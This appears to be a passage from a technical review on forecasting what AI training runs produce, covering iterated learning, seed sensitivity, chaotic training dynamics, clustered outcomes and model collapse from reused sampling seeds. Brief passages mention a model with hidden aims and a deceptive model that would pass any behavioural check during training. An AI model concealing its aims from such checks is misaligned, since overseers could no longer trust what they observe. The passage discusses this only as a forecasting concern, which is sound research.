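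How much each learner reveals about its hypothesis greatly affects how fast the chain reaches this outcome, but does not change the outcome itself. If the chance of an untypical datum falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the learners copy one another almost perfectly, and reducing the starting difference to 1 per cent takes about 970 generations instead of nine. With no untypical data at all, every learner adopts the first one's hypothesis, so a forecaster needs to know what that was. This is lock-in. Griffiths and Kalish call such hypotheses sinks, because a chain that enters one never leaves.

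The theorem also requires all the learners to share one prior. A developer who changes a network's design between generations may change its inductive biases, so the chain may never have time to settle. The learners must also sample from the posterior. If they adopt the most probable hypothesis instead, the result changes a great deal.

In the example, a learner who sees "a" then always adopts A, and one who sees "b" always adopts B. Each learner therefore matches the previous one 90 per cent of the time. The long-run share of A is 50 per cent instead of 70, and the loop gain is 0.8, so about a tenth of the starting difference remains after ten generations. The prior of A does not affect these numbers as long as it is between 0.5 and 0.9. Above 0.9, a single "b" is too little evidence to outweigh the prior, so every later learner adopts A. A forecaster who took the prior to be 0.89 when it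 was 0.91 would wrongly predict an even split.

Learners who adopt the most probable hypothesis can also exaggerate a preference. Suppose hypotheses A and B lead to the same behaviour in half of all situations, so the behaviour doesn't show which one produced it. A learner with a prior of 0.7 for A adopts A in every such case, and the long-run share of A rises to 92 per cent. If learners sampled hypotheses instead, the share would still end at 70 per cent.

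It is unclear whether training a neural network is more like choosing the most probable hypothesis or sampling from a posterior. Griffiths and Kalish note that ordinary network training can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis. But Mingard and colleagues compared training with random draws that amount to sampling from a posterior, with the random starting weights as the prior, and the results were similar. A forecaster would need to know which description is closer, because the same preference can lead to different long-run shares under each.

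Experiments with people give the theorem some support. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish and colleagues (2007) ran chains in which each participant learned how one quantity depends on another and passed their answers to the next person. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), who test the theory on language models in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, report that these chains reached a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relation they started from.

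A chain keeps switching between hypotheses even after it has converged to the prior. In the sampling example, it holds A for about eight generations on average, switches to B for three or four, and then switches back. The theorem gives a 70 per cent probability that the fiftieth learner will hold A, but nobody can say which hypothesis that learner will hold.

### Forecasting probabilities instead of single outcomes

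A forecaster might know that about seven training runs in ten produce a model with a certain behavior, even without being able to say what any one run will produce. The usual comparison is with weather and climate. Nobody can forecast the temperature on a particular day ten years from now, but a climatologist can estimate how often July days will be hotter than 30 degrees.

Such a forecast has to list the possible outcomes in advance, defined clearly enough that two people checking the finished model would agree on which occurred. "The model turns out honest" is too vague unless the forecaster names a test. Each outcome needs a probability, and if the outcomes exclude one another and cover every case, the probabilities must add up to 1. The forecaster also has to say which runs the probabilities describe, because a 70 per cent chance across different seeds of one fixed recipe is a different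 claim from a 70 per cent chance across laboratories that roughly copy the recipe.

The Brier score, a common measure of these forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event occurs in 70 per cent of runs, a forecaster who always says 70 per cent averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Always saying 50 per cent or always saying 90 per cent averages 0.25. Stating the true probability gives the best expected score, so forecasters gain nothing by overstating their certainty.

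A forecast can give correct probabilities and still be nearly useless. Before the first draw from a Pólya urn, the correct forecast gives every final share of red the same chance. A useful forecast must also give some outcomes clearly higher probabilities than others.

Such a forecast is hard to check against a single outcome, but history happens only once and a laboratory may train its largest model only once. If the true probability is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 50 per cent will outscore one who says 70 per cent on a single run three times in ten. It takes about 84 independent runs before the better forecaster's expected lead is twice the typical error due to luck. Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check, since ten runs without a disaster are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance of disaster as high as about one in four per run.

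Researchers can partly test a probability forecast about a large model by training many small models with the same recipe and counting the outcomes, if they have reason to believe that the proportions carry over. Forecasters can also make many predictions about one large run and check whether the events they rated 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. But one chance event in training may determine several of the outcomes, so a hundred predictions about one run can provide much less evidence than one prediction about each of a hundred runs.

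A single history can provide many draws if it keeps moving between its possible outcomes. An observer who watched one long chain of sampling learners would find them holding A about 70 per cent of the time. Neighbouring generations resemble each other, so about four generations in the example provide as much information as one independent draw. Watching longer does not help with a process that locks in. An observer who sees one Pólya urn settle at 80 per cent red cannot tell from it that other urns settle elsewhere. If early accidents in AI development lock in, the record of what happened will not show how likely the alternatives were.

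A probability can still guide a decision about a single run. A developer who estimates a one-in-ten chance that a run will produce a model with hidden aims has good reason to add safeguards. The result of that run will provide very little evidence about whether the estimate was right.

### Chance sensitivity and steerability

Both forms of forecast usually assume that nobody is trying to change the outcome. Chance sensitivity is how much outcomes vary with the random seed and other accidents. Steerability is how easily someone can reach a different outcome on purpose. A training method can be highly steerable even if it has almost no chance sensitivity.

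The "50 bits" argument in the replies to Hebbar and Hubinger's post depends on this difference. The commenter imagined a training method in which all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same attractor. Someone looking for another outcome by trying new seeds would need about 10¹⁵ runs, or some 32 million years at one run per second. A simple change to the training method can provide the same 50 bits of selection in a single run.

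Suppose that each starting weight has an even chance of being small, and that the unusual outcome requires 50 particular weights to be small at once. Random starts would produce this about once in 10¹⁵ tries. A penalty on large weights shrinks all 50 together, without the developer needing to know which 50 matter. The figure of one in 10¹⁵ shows what is possible. It is not an estimate for the commenter's network, because nobody measured how often random starts lead to the boundary that the commenter produced with such a penalty.

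Developers may also be able to steer the outcome by changing the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. This is easy to do because the rate is a single number. According to *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM*, runs that share a basin at reasonable learning rates can end up in different basins if the rate is very large.

Repeating a training recipe with a hundred random seeds measures how sensitive the result is to chance, but gives almost no information about how easily developers can steer it. To measure that, researchers have to look for changes that alter the result, for example by varying the penalties, the learning rate or the order of the data. If changes that take little effort can alter the result, an outside forecaster also has to predict what the developers will do.

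The effect of a deliberate change also depends on where in the process it acts. In the chain of sampling learners, altering one generation's data has almost no effect ten generations later, because the loop gain is 0.6. Changing every learner's prior from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the long-run share of A to 80 per cent. In a Pólya urn, a single intervention can have a large lasting effect, but only if it comes early. Adding ten red balls to an urn with one ball of each colour raises the expected final share of red from 50 to 92 per cent. Adding them to an urn with 500 balls of each colour raises it by only half a percentage point.

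Developers can use a system's high sensitivity to chance to steer its outcome. If three runs in ten produce the outcome they want, ten runs will produce it at least once 97 per cent of the time, and the developers can keep that model and discard the rest. This works only if they can afford ten runs and recognise the right model, but Hubinger's deceptive model would pass any check based on how it behaves in training.

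## Whether tiny differences change what a training run learns

A network that trains once on a fixed set of examples does not affect the data it sees, but its training still contains a feedback loop. Each step computes a correction from the current weights, and the next correction depends on the corrected weights. A difference between two nearly identical networks can therefore grow or shrink during training, and researchers can measure this by training the two side by side.

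### Changing a single weight

A new seed changes all the starting weights and the order of the data at once, so repeating a run with one does not show how small a difference is enough to matter. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) train a network up to a chosen step, copy it, and make a small random change to one of the two copies. They then finish training both on the same examples, in the same order, with the same random distortions of the images. Without the change, the copies end up identical, so any difference at the end comes from the change. They vary the size of the change and the step at which they make it to find out when training is sensitive and how small a change can affect the result.

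Most of their experiments use ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. To compare the finished copies, they need to know whether both lie in the same basin. The test uses the loss, which is the error score that training reduces. They move in a straight line from one copy's weights to the other's and compute the loss of the blended network at 11 points along the way. If the copies share a basin, the blends work about as well as the copies themselves. If the copies are in different basins, the loss rises in between. The loss barrier is the largest such rise:

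barrier = largest value of L(aA + (1 − a)B) − [a L(A) + (1 − a) L(B)], for a between 0 and 1

Here A and B are the two sets of weights and L is the loss. If both copies have a loss of 0.13 and the half-and-half blend has a loss of 1.13, the barrier is at least 1.

Changing a single weight before training began was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks. The change was much smaller than the rounding differences that graphics processors introduce, so two ordinary runs from the same seed are subject to larger disturbances than this unless their developers force the hardware to calculate identically. The finished networks all classified between 88 and 90 per cent of the test pictures correctly, so the barrier could not be detected from their scores.

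The same small changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5 per cent of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. By the halfway point, only a change about a tenth as large as the network's starting weights still produced a barrier. Training was more stable when the network was wider and shallower, or when the learning rate rose more gradually at the start. Combining the two lowered the barriers further but did not remove them for changes made at the beginning of training.

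A barrier can also appear between two networks that differ only in the order of neurons within a layer, even though reordering neurons along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would line up the two trained copies, but this did not lower the barriers. The search may have missed the right reordering, although the same method does lower barriers between networks that start from different random weights.

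Networks that had already learned another task were orders of magnitude more stable. In one experiment, a larger image network first learned to sort photographs into 100 classes and then trained on CIFAR-10. Changes of 0.001 per cent and 1 per cent at the start of this second stage both led to a barrier of zero, to two decimal places. The copies' weights still drifted apart, by 39 and 40 units respectively.

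Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. On two of the tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, versions with more pre-training were also less stable. They suspect that a model can fit its pre-training text so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this.

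### How the difference grows

The growth that Kwok and colleagues measured does not match chaos, although their paper's title refers to it. Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially. Copies that began with changes of very different sizes also diverged along nearly the same curve, whereas in a chaotic system a smaller change would take longer to reach a given size. Kwok and colleagues leave open why the curves were so similar.

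A network with only one weight, w, is enough to show how a run can be sensitive early and insensitive later without being chaotic. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use the loss w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a hump between them at 0. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, moves the weight downhill in proportion to the slope:

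new w = w − η(w³ − w)

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies a small difference by 1.1 near the hump and by 0.8 near either minimum. Two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 separate slowly, and after 100 steps one is close to 1 and the other close to −1. The loss is −1/4 at both minima and 0 halfway between them, so the barrier is 1/4. But if someone shifts the first run by the same 0.002 after it has reached 0.5, it still settles at 1. The separation near the hump is plain growth, like that of the particles on the upside-down bowl, and each run then locks in.

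A larger learning rate changes this. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2η, so when η is above 1, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight farther away than before. Further out, the loss is steep enough to send the weight back toward the minimum. Raising η further makes the motion chaotic, because the steps both stretch differences and fold them back into a limited range.

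Jiménez-González and colleagues looked for the same transition in a real network with about 50,000 weights, trained to read handwritten digits. Every step used all the training examples, which removed chance from the run. They changed each starting weight by at most a hundred-millionth and measured how far the changed copies moved from the original after each epoch, or pass through the data. At a learning rate of 10, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 epochs and then levelled off. The Lyapunov exponent averaged about 0.68 per epoch over 50 different starts, so differences nearly doubled every epoch, much as they do at each step of the rule 4x(1 − x). Over 30 epochs, that rate multiplies a difference about 700 million times.

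At low learning rates, no starting point led to exponential separation. The transition came at rates between 1 and 10, and at about 7.5 nearly every starting point led to exponential separation. The networks also reached 90 per cent accuracy in the fewest epochs at about that rate. At a rate of 20, they learned nothing useful. Jiménez-González and colleagues think that large, erratic steps let training search more widely before it settles. They found similar results for deeper networks, other designs and other datasets. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) had already reported sensitivity to tiny differences at rates where the loss falls faster.

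In a follow-up to their earlier work, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) reduce the whole network to a single number at each epoch, calculated from its distances to its own earlier and later states. That number is enough to recover the Lyapunov exponent. It also gives the time after which exponential separation stops, which works as a prediction horizon for the early part of the run.

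A developer who chooses a learning rate for speed may therefore also choose one that makes training sensitive to tiny differences. It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary training, which uses small random batches and usually lowers the learning rate towards the end. The experiments used all the data at every step and kept unusually large learning rates fixed throughout. Even where the exponent was positive, differences grew exponentially only for the first few dozen epochs, so "chaos" describes at most an early phase of some runs. In the image networks of Kwok and colleagues, sensitivity fell as training went on, which is closer to how an urn behaves as it fills.

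### Chaotic tasks and fractal rewards

A network that learns by reward to control a machine can meet chaos in the machine itself. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, studied this in tasks such as balancing a double pendulum. RL methods usually discount later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much, where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose a tiny change δ in the controller grows as δe^(λt). It reaches full size after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps, and rewards from then on carry a weight of γ to that power. This weight equals δᵖ, where

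p = −ln γ / λ

If the Lyapunov exponent λ is larger than −ln γ, then p is below 1, and a small change to the controller can cause a much larger change in the total reward. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, p is about 0.1, so making the change to the controller a million times smaller makes its effect on the reward only four times smaller. The graph of reward against the controller's weights can then be fractal, meaning jagged at every scale, so training has no slope to follow.

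RL nevertheless succeeds at many such tasks, which Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, attribute to the random noise that the controller adds to its actions during training. Because of this noise, training follows an average of the reward over many nearby actions, which blurs the jagged graph the way heat spreads out from hot spots. Too little noise leaves the graph jagged, while too much wipes out a narrow peak around the best controller. Both failures occurred when they trained a simulated one-legged robot to stand.

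*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) proves that the probability distribution of the total reward can change smoothly with the starting state even where individual trajectories separate exponentially. The proof assumes that randomness, such as noise in the sensors or actions, blurs the result of each step, which may not hold for a perfectly observed, deterministic chaotic system. On some control tasks, methods that learn the distribution earned more reward than similar methods that learn only its average.

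### When different weights give different answers

A loss barrier shows that two runs reached different weights, but not how differently the finished networks behave. Speck and Shepard (2026) show in *Learned, Then Lost* that networks can behave similarly even when their weights are far apart. They trained 32 language models from scratch, each with 124 million weights, using eight seeds and four runs per seed. They kept one run per seed unchanged as a reference. In each of the other three, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch at step 200 of 9,536.

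The replacement moved the finished weights 44 per cent as far as a change of seed would have, but the barrier was only 3 per cent as high. Fifty steps after the replacement, models that had seen the new passage predicted it better than models that had not, for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage. They made the change about 2 per cent of the way through training, so a change in the first few steps might have a greater effect.

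Two models can also behave differently when their losses are almost equal. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and made a change of nominal size 0.00001 to its weights at step 2,000. After 200 more steps, the changed and unchanged copies gave different most likely next words in 35.7 per cent of cases, although their losses were almost equal. In a test of everyday physics, 28 of 200 answers changed while accuracy stayed at exactly 56 per cent. Each question has two options, so the change must have corrected 14 mistakes and introduced 14 new ones. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of the answers.

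This can happen when two words are nearly tied. If a model gives them probabilities of 30.1 and 30.0 per cent, a tiny shift can reverse their order while barely changing the loss. Each word the model writes depends on the ones before it, so one reversal can change the rest of the text. If two copies of the model have a 2 per cent chance of disagreeing at each word, independently of the other words, about a third of their 20-word continuations will contain at least one disagreement.

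The timing of the sensitive period varied with the seed. Of the steps that Liu and colleagues sampled, the most sensitive was step 1,500, 2,000 or 3,500. Changing the optimizer's running averages of past corrections had about as much effect as changing the weights, so a forecaster who has only a half-trained model's weights lacks part of what determines its next updates.

This late sensitivity and the rapid stabilisation that Kwok and colleagues saw in image networks can both hold if the copies stay in one basin but resolve near-ties differently. Kwok and colleagues note that networks with no barrier between them can perform differently on individual examples. Model size or earlier training may also reduce the sensitivity. When Liu and colleagues continued training an OLMo model with about 1.5 billion weights, the copies disagreed on only 2.3 per cent of next words after 1,000 steps, and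 on about 1 per cent of test answers.

### Two clusters of outcomes

Reversed near-ties are scattered and largely cancel out in the average. It would matter more if runs with equally good training scores had learned different rules. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training hundreds of small networks on simple tasks. For one task, they trained 200 networks of each size, with different seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into a low cluster and a high cluster, with few runs in between.

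As the networks grew, the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent and the average score of those runs both rose mostly gradually, but the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one. There was also a true threshold in the number of layers. Networks with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful runs appeared abruptly once there were three layers. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were well past that threshold.

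A gradually rising chance of success can look like a sudden gain in ability because researchers usually train only one model of each size. Suppose the chance of success is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five increasing sizes. If many researchers each train one model at every size, 57 per cent of them will see failure up to some size and success from then on, but the jump may appear at any size from the second to the fifth. Another 41 per cent will see a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded. Using the same seed at every size does not help, because one seed gives unrelated starting weights to networks of different sizes. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed produced a sudden jump and another an almost straight line.

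They then looked for clusters in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. Because pre-training it 80 times would have cost too much, they made 80 copies, put new random weights into the last attention layer and the output layer of each, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions.

| Share of exam questions in the data | Scores of the 80 copies |
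|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent, so the copies that scored near zero had not learned to give an answer in the required form. The copies therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned the format, and much less in their knowledge of the exam subjects. Every copy of a larger version, with 1.5 billion weights, learned the format when only 10 per cent of the data was exam questions. At lower shares, its copies split into clusters. The larger version also went through the data five times instead of two, so its size may not be the only reason for the difference.

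Scores with a pass mark can create an artificial gap between success and failure. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues also measured how much probability each copy assigned to the right answers, and still found the clusters. The copies' ordinary training losses formed a single smooth group, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the split.

More relevant data made the outcome predictable in the Qwen experiment, but not in a grammar task. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. Given "The dog that can swim will bark", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary and produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?" The other rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training data also contained other sentences, and Zhao and colleagues varied the share of these that favoured the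 correct rule. They trained 80 models from scratch on each mixture. Some models learned the wrong rule even when all the other sentences favoured the correct one.

Making the models larger did not make the runs more alike either. Each larger model was more consistent, but the models differed more from one another. With three layers and 90 per cent favourable sentences, the models scored around 70 per cent and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most always used the correct rule, but some always used the wrong one. Hebbar and Hubinger were most concerned about this kind of difference.

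These experiments do not show how often large models split this way. The networks that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch were very small. The Qwen copies shared nearly all their pre-trained weights, which could make them more alike than independent runs. But they also had random new layers, a disturbance that ordinary training does not include.

### Full pre-training, repeated

Researchers can directly measure how much a tiny difference, such as a change of seed, affects the outcome by repeating the whole of pre-training with the same recipe. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Training followed a highly consistent course across seeds and sizes, apart from some outlier runs. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines nine variants of the PolyPythias model with 160 million weights. Three change the seed, three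 change only the order of the data and three change only the starting weights. On sentences in which a name occurs twice, all nine went through a stage of scoring below chance, but their lowest scores ranged from 14.7 to 36.3 per cent.

Average test scores vary little between seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-weight model averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 per cent. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two sets of training text, with five runs of a 400-million-weight model on each. The worst run on the better set beat the best run on the other, so one run on each would have been enough to rank the two sets correctly.

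Narrower results are less reliable. Another experiment with the same 3-billion-weight models tested whether a short first stage of training on artificial bracket sequences improves grammar. The effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports unexpectedly large variation between three runs of identical set-ups with this kind of first stage in several languages.

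Fine-tuning can add further variation. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measures human-like errors of judgement in models fine-tuned on the same data with three random seeds. Some of these biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. However, averages over the seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the original fine-tuned model. A forecaster could therefore predict the typical strength of a bias better than its strength in any one new model.

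Safety behaviour shows a similar division. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 75 full pre-training runs of billion-weight models. They found that the training data strongly affected how often a model refused harmful requests, but which requests it refused depended mostly on the individual run and changed even when they repeated a run from the same seed.

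## Whether a model's own output, fed back to it, widens or narrows differences

In self-training, each generation of a model learns from text that the previous generation wrote. This can change the variety within one model's output, such as how many different phrases it uses. It can also change the spread between runs, which is how much outcomes differ when only the seed or another tiny detail of the recipe changes. The two can move in opposite directions, for example when each run ends up repeating a single phrase that no other run repeats.

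### Drift

The simplest model of self-training tracks one number, the probability p that a language model writes "sofa" rather than "couch". The model writes n texts that each mention the object once, and the share that use "sofa" becomes the next model's p. On average this share equals p, but individual samples vary. With p at one half and n at 100, the standard deviation of the share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The next model starts from the new share, and the old one has no further effect.

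These errors add up until a sample happens to contain only one of the words. The other word then cannot come back, so the share stays at 0 or 1. Because the expected share never changes, the chance of ending at 1 equals the starting share. If "sofa" starts at 30 per cent, it becomes the only word in 30 per cent of chains.

To calculate how fast variety shrinks, we can measure it as the chance that two random texts by the same model use different words, which is 2p(1 − p). When a new model writes two texts, it in effect copies the word in each from a random one of the n texts in its training sample. With probability 1/n it copies from the same text twice, and the words match. Otherwise it copies from two different texts by the old model, and these differ as often as before. Expected variety is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. With n = 100, half of it is gone after about 69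 generations, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5.

A forecaster can predict how fast variety disappears, but not which word survives. As each chain loses variety, the chains also grow more different from one another. Among chains that all start at one half, the average of p(1 − p) within chains and the variance of p between chains always add up to one quarter. By generation 69 each is about one eighth, so p has a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points across chains.

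Pólya's urn also has an average loop gain of 1, but it keeps every old ball, so each new ball changes the proportions less. If a chain discards its old data, the effect of new data doesn't shrink in this way, and the word proportions keep changing until one of the words disappears.

Rare words usually disappear first. A word with a 1 per cent share is missing from a sample of 100 texts 37 per cent of the time, while a word with a 50 per cent share is practically never missing. Researchers call the progressive degradation of models trained on their own output "model collapse", and the loss of rare forms is one of its signs. Guo and colleagues mention a review that found eight different definitions of the term.

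Drift is slow when samples are large. With 2,100 texts per generation, the "sofa" model needs about 1,455 generations to lose half its variety. Yet researchers have reported repeated phrases within ten generations in some experiments with language models, so drift alone cannot explain the repetition.

### The same random numbers twice

In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that one cause of narrowing is reusing the same random seed to pick words each time a model generates text. They had a language model with 1.6 billion weights continue 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, kept 2,100 of the continuations and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They repeated this for three generations. Two of their runs differed only in the line of code that set the seed, which was 42 in every generation of one run and 42 plus 1,000 times the generation number in the other. They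 measured variety by dividing the number of different four-word phrases in 800 texts by the total number. Both runs started at 0.98. After three generations, the run that reused its seed had fallen to 0.15, while the other was at 0.95.

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a separate program picks one. Liu and Han used vLLM, which draws a random number for each word in the vocabulary, divides the word's probability by that number, and picks the word with the largest result. Because the random numbers follow an exponential distribution, each word is picked with exactly the probability the model gave it.

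A word that draws a very small random number has an advantage. Normally, the favored words differ from text to text. But when a user gives vLLM one seed for a whole batch of prompts, every text in the batch gets the same numbers at the same position. In one batch, the word "in" drew an unusually small number at one position and appeared there in 262 of 800 texts, when about five would have been normal. No test on a single text could reveal this, because each text alone is a proper random sample.

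Suppose a word has probability p at some position in every text and draws the number x there. Liu and Han show that it then wins in about this share of the texts:

w = e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

For example, a word with a probability of 5 per cent, whose number is just small enough to be among the lowest 5 per cent (x is about 0.051), wins in 38 per cent of the texts. Fine-tuning on those texts raises its probability. Liu and Han use a simple rule for this step, in which training closes some fraction of the gap between p and w. If that fraction is one half, p rises to 21 per cent. If later generations reuse the same random numbers, the word wins in 83 per cent of the texts in the next generation, then 95 per cent, then 98 per cent.

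A word can grow without being this lucky. Under the rule, its share p grows whenever x is below p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p) and shrinks whenever x is above that limit. For a word at 5 per cent the limit is 0.158, and about one random number in seven is smaller. When the same numbers are replayed, a word with any x below 1 has a tipping point between 0 and 1. Its share falls towards 0 if it starts below that point and rises towards 1 if it starts above it, so a word that would disappear from a low starting share would take over from a high enough one.

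If each generation draws new numbers, the push disappears, because the average of w over all possible draws is exactly p, and only drift remains. But the steps are much larger when all the texts share their numbers. For a rare word, the variance of a step is about a thousand times what 2,100 independent texts would produce, which in the "sofa" model is equivalent to learning from about two texts.

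Liu and Han separated the two effects by testing four seed rules on two models:

| Seed rule | Texts in a batch share their numbers | Numbers return in every generation | Variety, 1.6-billion-weight model | Variety, 3-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed, always reused | Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| One seed, changed each generation | Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
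| A seed for each text, reused | No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| A seed for each text, changed each generation | No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Variety collapses within three generations only when the random numbers are both shared across texts and reused in each generation. Each condition was run as a single chain, but repeating a chain with the same seed changed the final variety score by at most 0.017, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.8. Across seven models from five families, reusing the seed lowered the score to between 0.045 and 0.38, while giving each text its own seed kept it at 0.98 or above.

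The effect did not appear when Liu and Han lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. Liu and Han suggest that at the lower setting, fewer words have a moderate probability in many different texts, leaving few for the lottery to favour. All the models had 1 to 4 billion weights, and the experiments used one fine-tuning recipe.

The seed also determined which phrase took over. In the 1.6-billion-weight model's chain, the phrase that finally filled every text was a meaningless string of capitalised words. It appeared in none of the prompts and in none of the first generation's texts when each text had its own seed. The table gives the percentage of texts that contained it in each generation, along with the phrases that had led earlier:

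| Phrase | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "originally intended for only" | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| "La County Public Library" | 1.3 | 18.6 | 25.9 | 0.8 |
| "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" | 0.3 | 2.0 | 72.1 | 100.0 |

The phrase that eventually won appeared in only 2 of the 800 texts at the start, and it was still not in the lead after one generation. Knowing the seed helps with prediction, since Liu and Han could rebuild the random numbers and recover 98 per cent of the words in a sample of the original texts. The same phrases also spread in different models that number their vocabulary in the same way. "Car wash" was in 67 per cent of one Qwen model's texts after two generations and in 93 per cent of another's after three. But several phrases start with lucky numbers, and the simple rule does not predict which of them will win. The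 rule also implies that the models whose first texts shared the most openings should collapse soonest, but in a mixed group of thirteen models, those models tended to keep the most variety.

By the third generation, the phrase came from the model's weights as well as from the shared random seed. When Liu and Han gave each text its own seed again, most of the variety returned, but 46 per cent of the texts still contained the phrase.

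Changing the shared seed each generation slows this process without stopping it. In the 3-billion-weight model's chain, the phrase "British Army Chief General" was absent for three generations, appeared in 3.4 per cent of texts in the fourth and reached 14.5 per cent by the eighth. In a third model's chain, a phrase rose from 7 to 30 per cent in one generation.

With independent seeds, five of eight models changed only slowly, but three became incoherent within three generations. One of these three produced long runs of symbols in 93 per cent of its texts, yet still scored nearly 1 for variety because the nonsense differed from text to text.

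Liu and Han found the same fault, shared seeds, in a separate published study of model collapse that fine-tuned a 27-billion-weight model. In the data released for one round, three quarters of the rows were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each. They did not establish how much of that study's reported collapse came from the duplication, or how many other reports of fast collapse have the same cause.

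### Chains that grow more alike

Guo and colleagues found that runs with different seeds became more alike over ten generations, although drift and replayed random numbers both amplify accidents and so should move runs apart. They trained two 7-billion-weight models in chains of ten generations, with 50,000 passages per generation and five seeds for each condition. Their measure of divergence between runs, which is zero when two runs have identical distributions, fell from 0.042 at the start to 0.019 in the tenth generation.

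With samples that large, drift has little effect. In the "sofa" model with 50,000 texts, ten generations of drift move an even split by less than one percentage point. The text changes because of the bias that every generation shares. The models in these chains increasingly wrote "wringed" for "wrung", and irregular verb forms in English fell by 43 per cent. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32 per cent of its original diversity, while the most frequent quarter kept 88 per cent. All five runs lost much the same things, so variety within each run and the spread between runs both shrank. This fits the theorem about chains of Bayesian learners, if a network's built-in preferences act as the prior.

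Guo and colleagues also started some chains from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. They scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical forms. Over ten generations, the score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in the chains started from natural text and from 0.52 to 0.33 in those started from regular text. The difference shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, an average loop gain of about 0.84 per generation.

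The runs converged, but their path was hard to extrapolate. The chains from natural text rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell, so a forecast based on only those three generations would have got the direction wrong. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the same original model in each generation also helped the runs converge, because it brought back the same biases.

A conversation between two copies of a model is a faster loop. The weights stay fixed, but each reply becomes part of the text that the other copy responds to. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of various models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style. The conversations started in a common region of this space and then separated by model. The same pattern appeared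 when neutral roles replaced those of supporter and opponent. When they repeated selected settings with three seeds, the conversations ended in similar states.

Ko and Geiping use a score to show that these end states are distinct, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The score is the average squared distance between two models' end states divided by the spread of one model's end states. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the average squared distance already includes that spread, so the score cannot fall below 1 even if the two groups are identical. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are more convincing.

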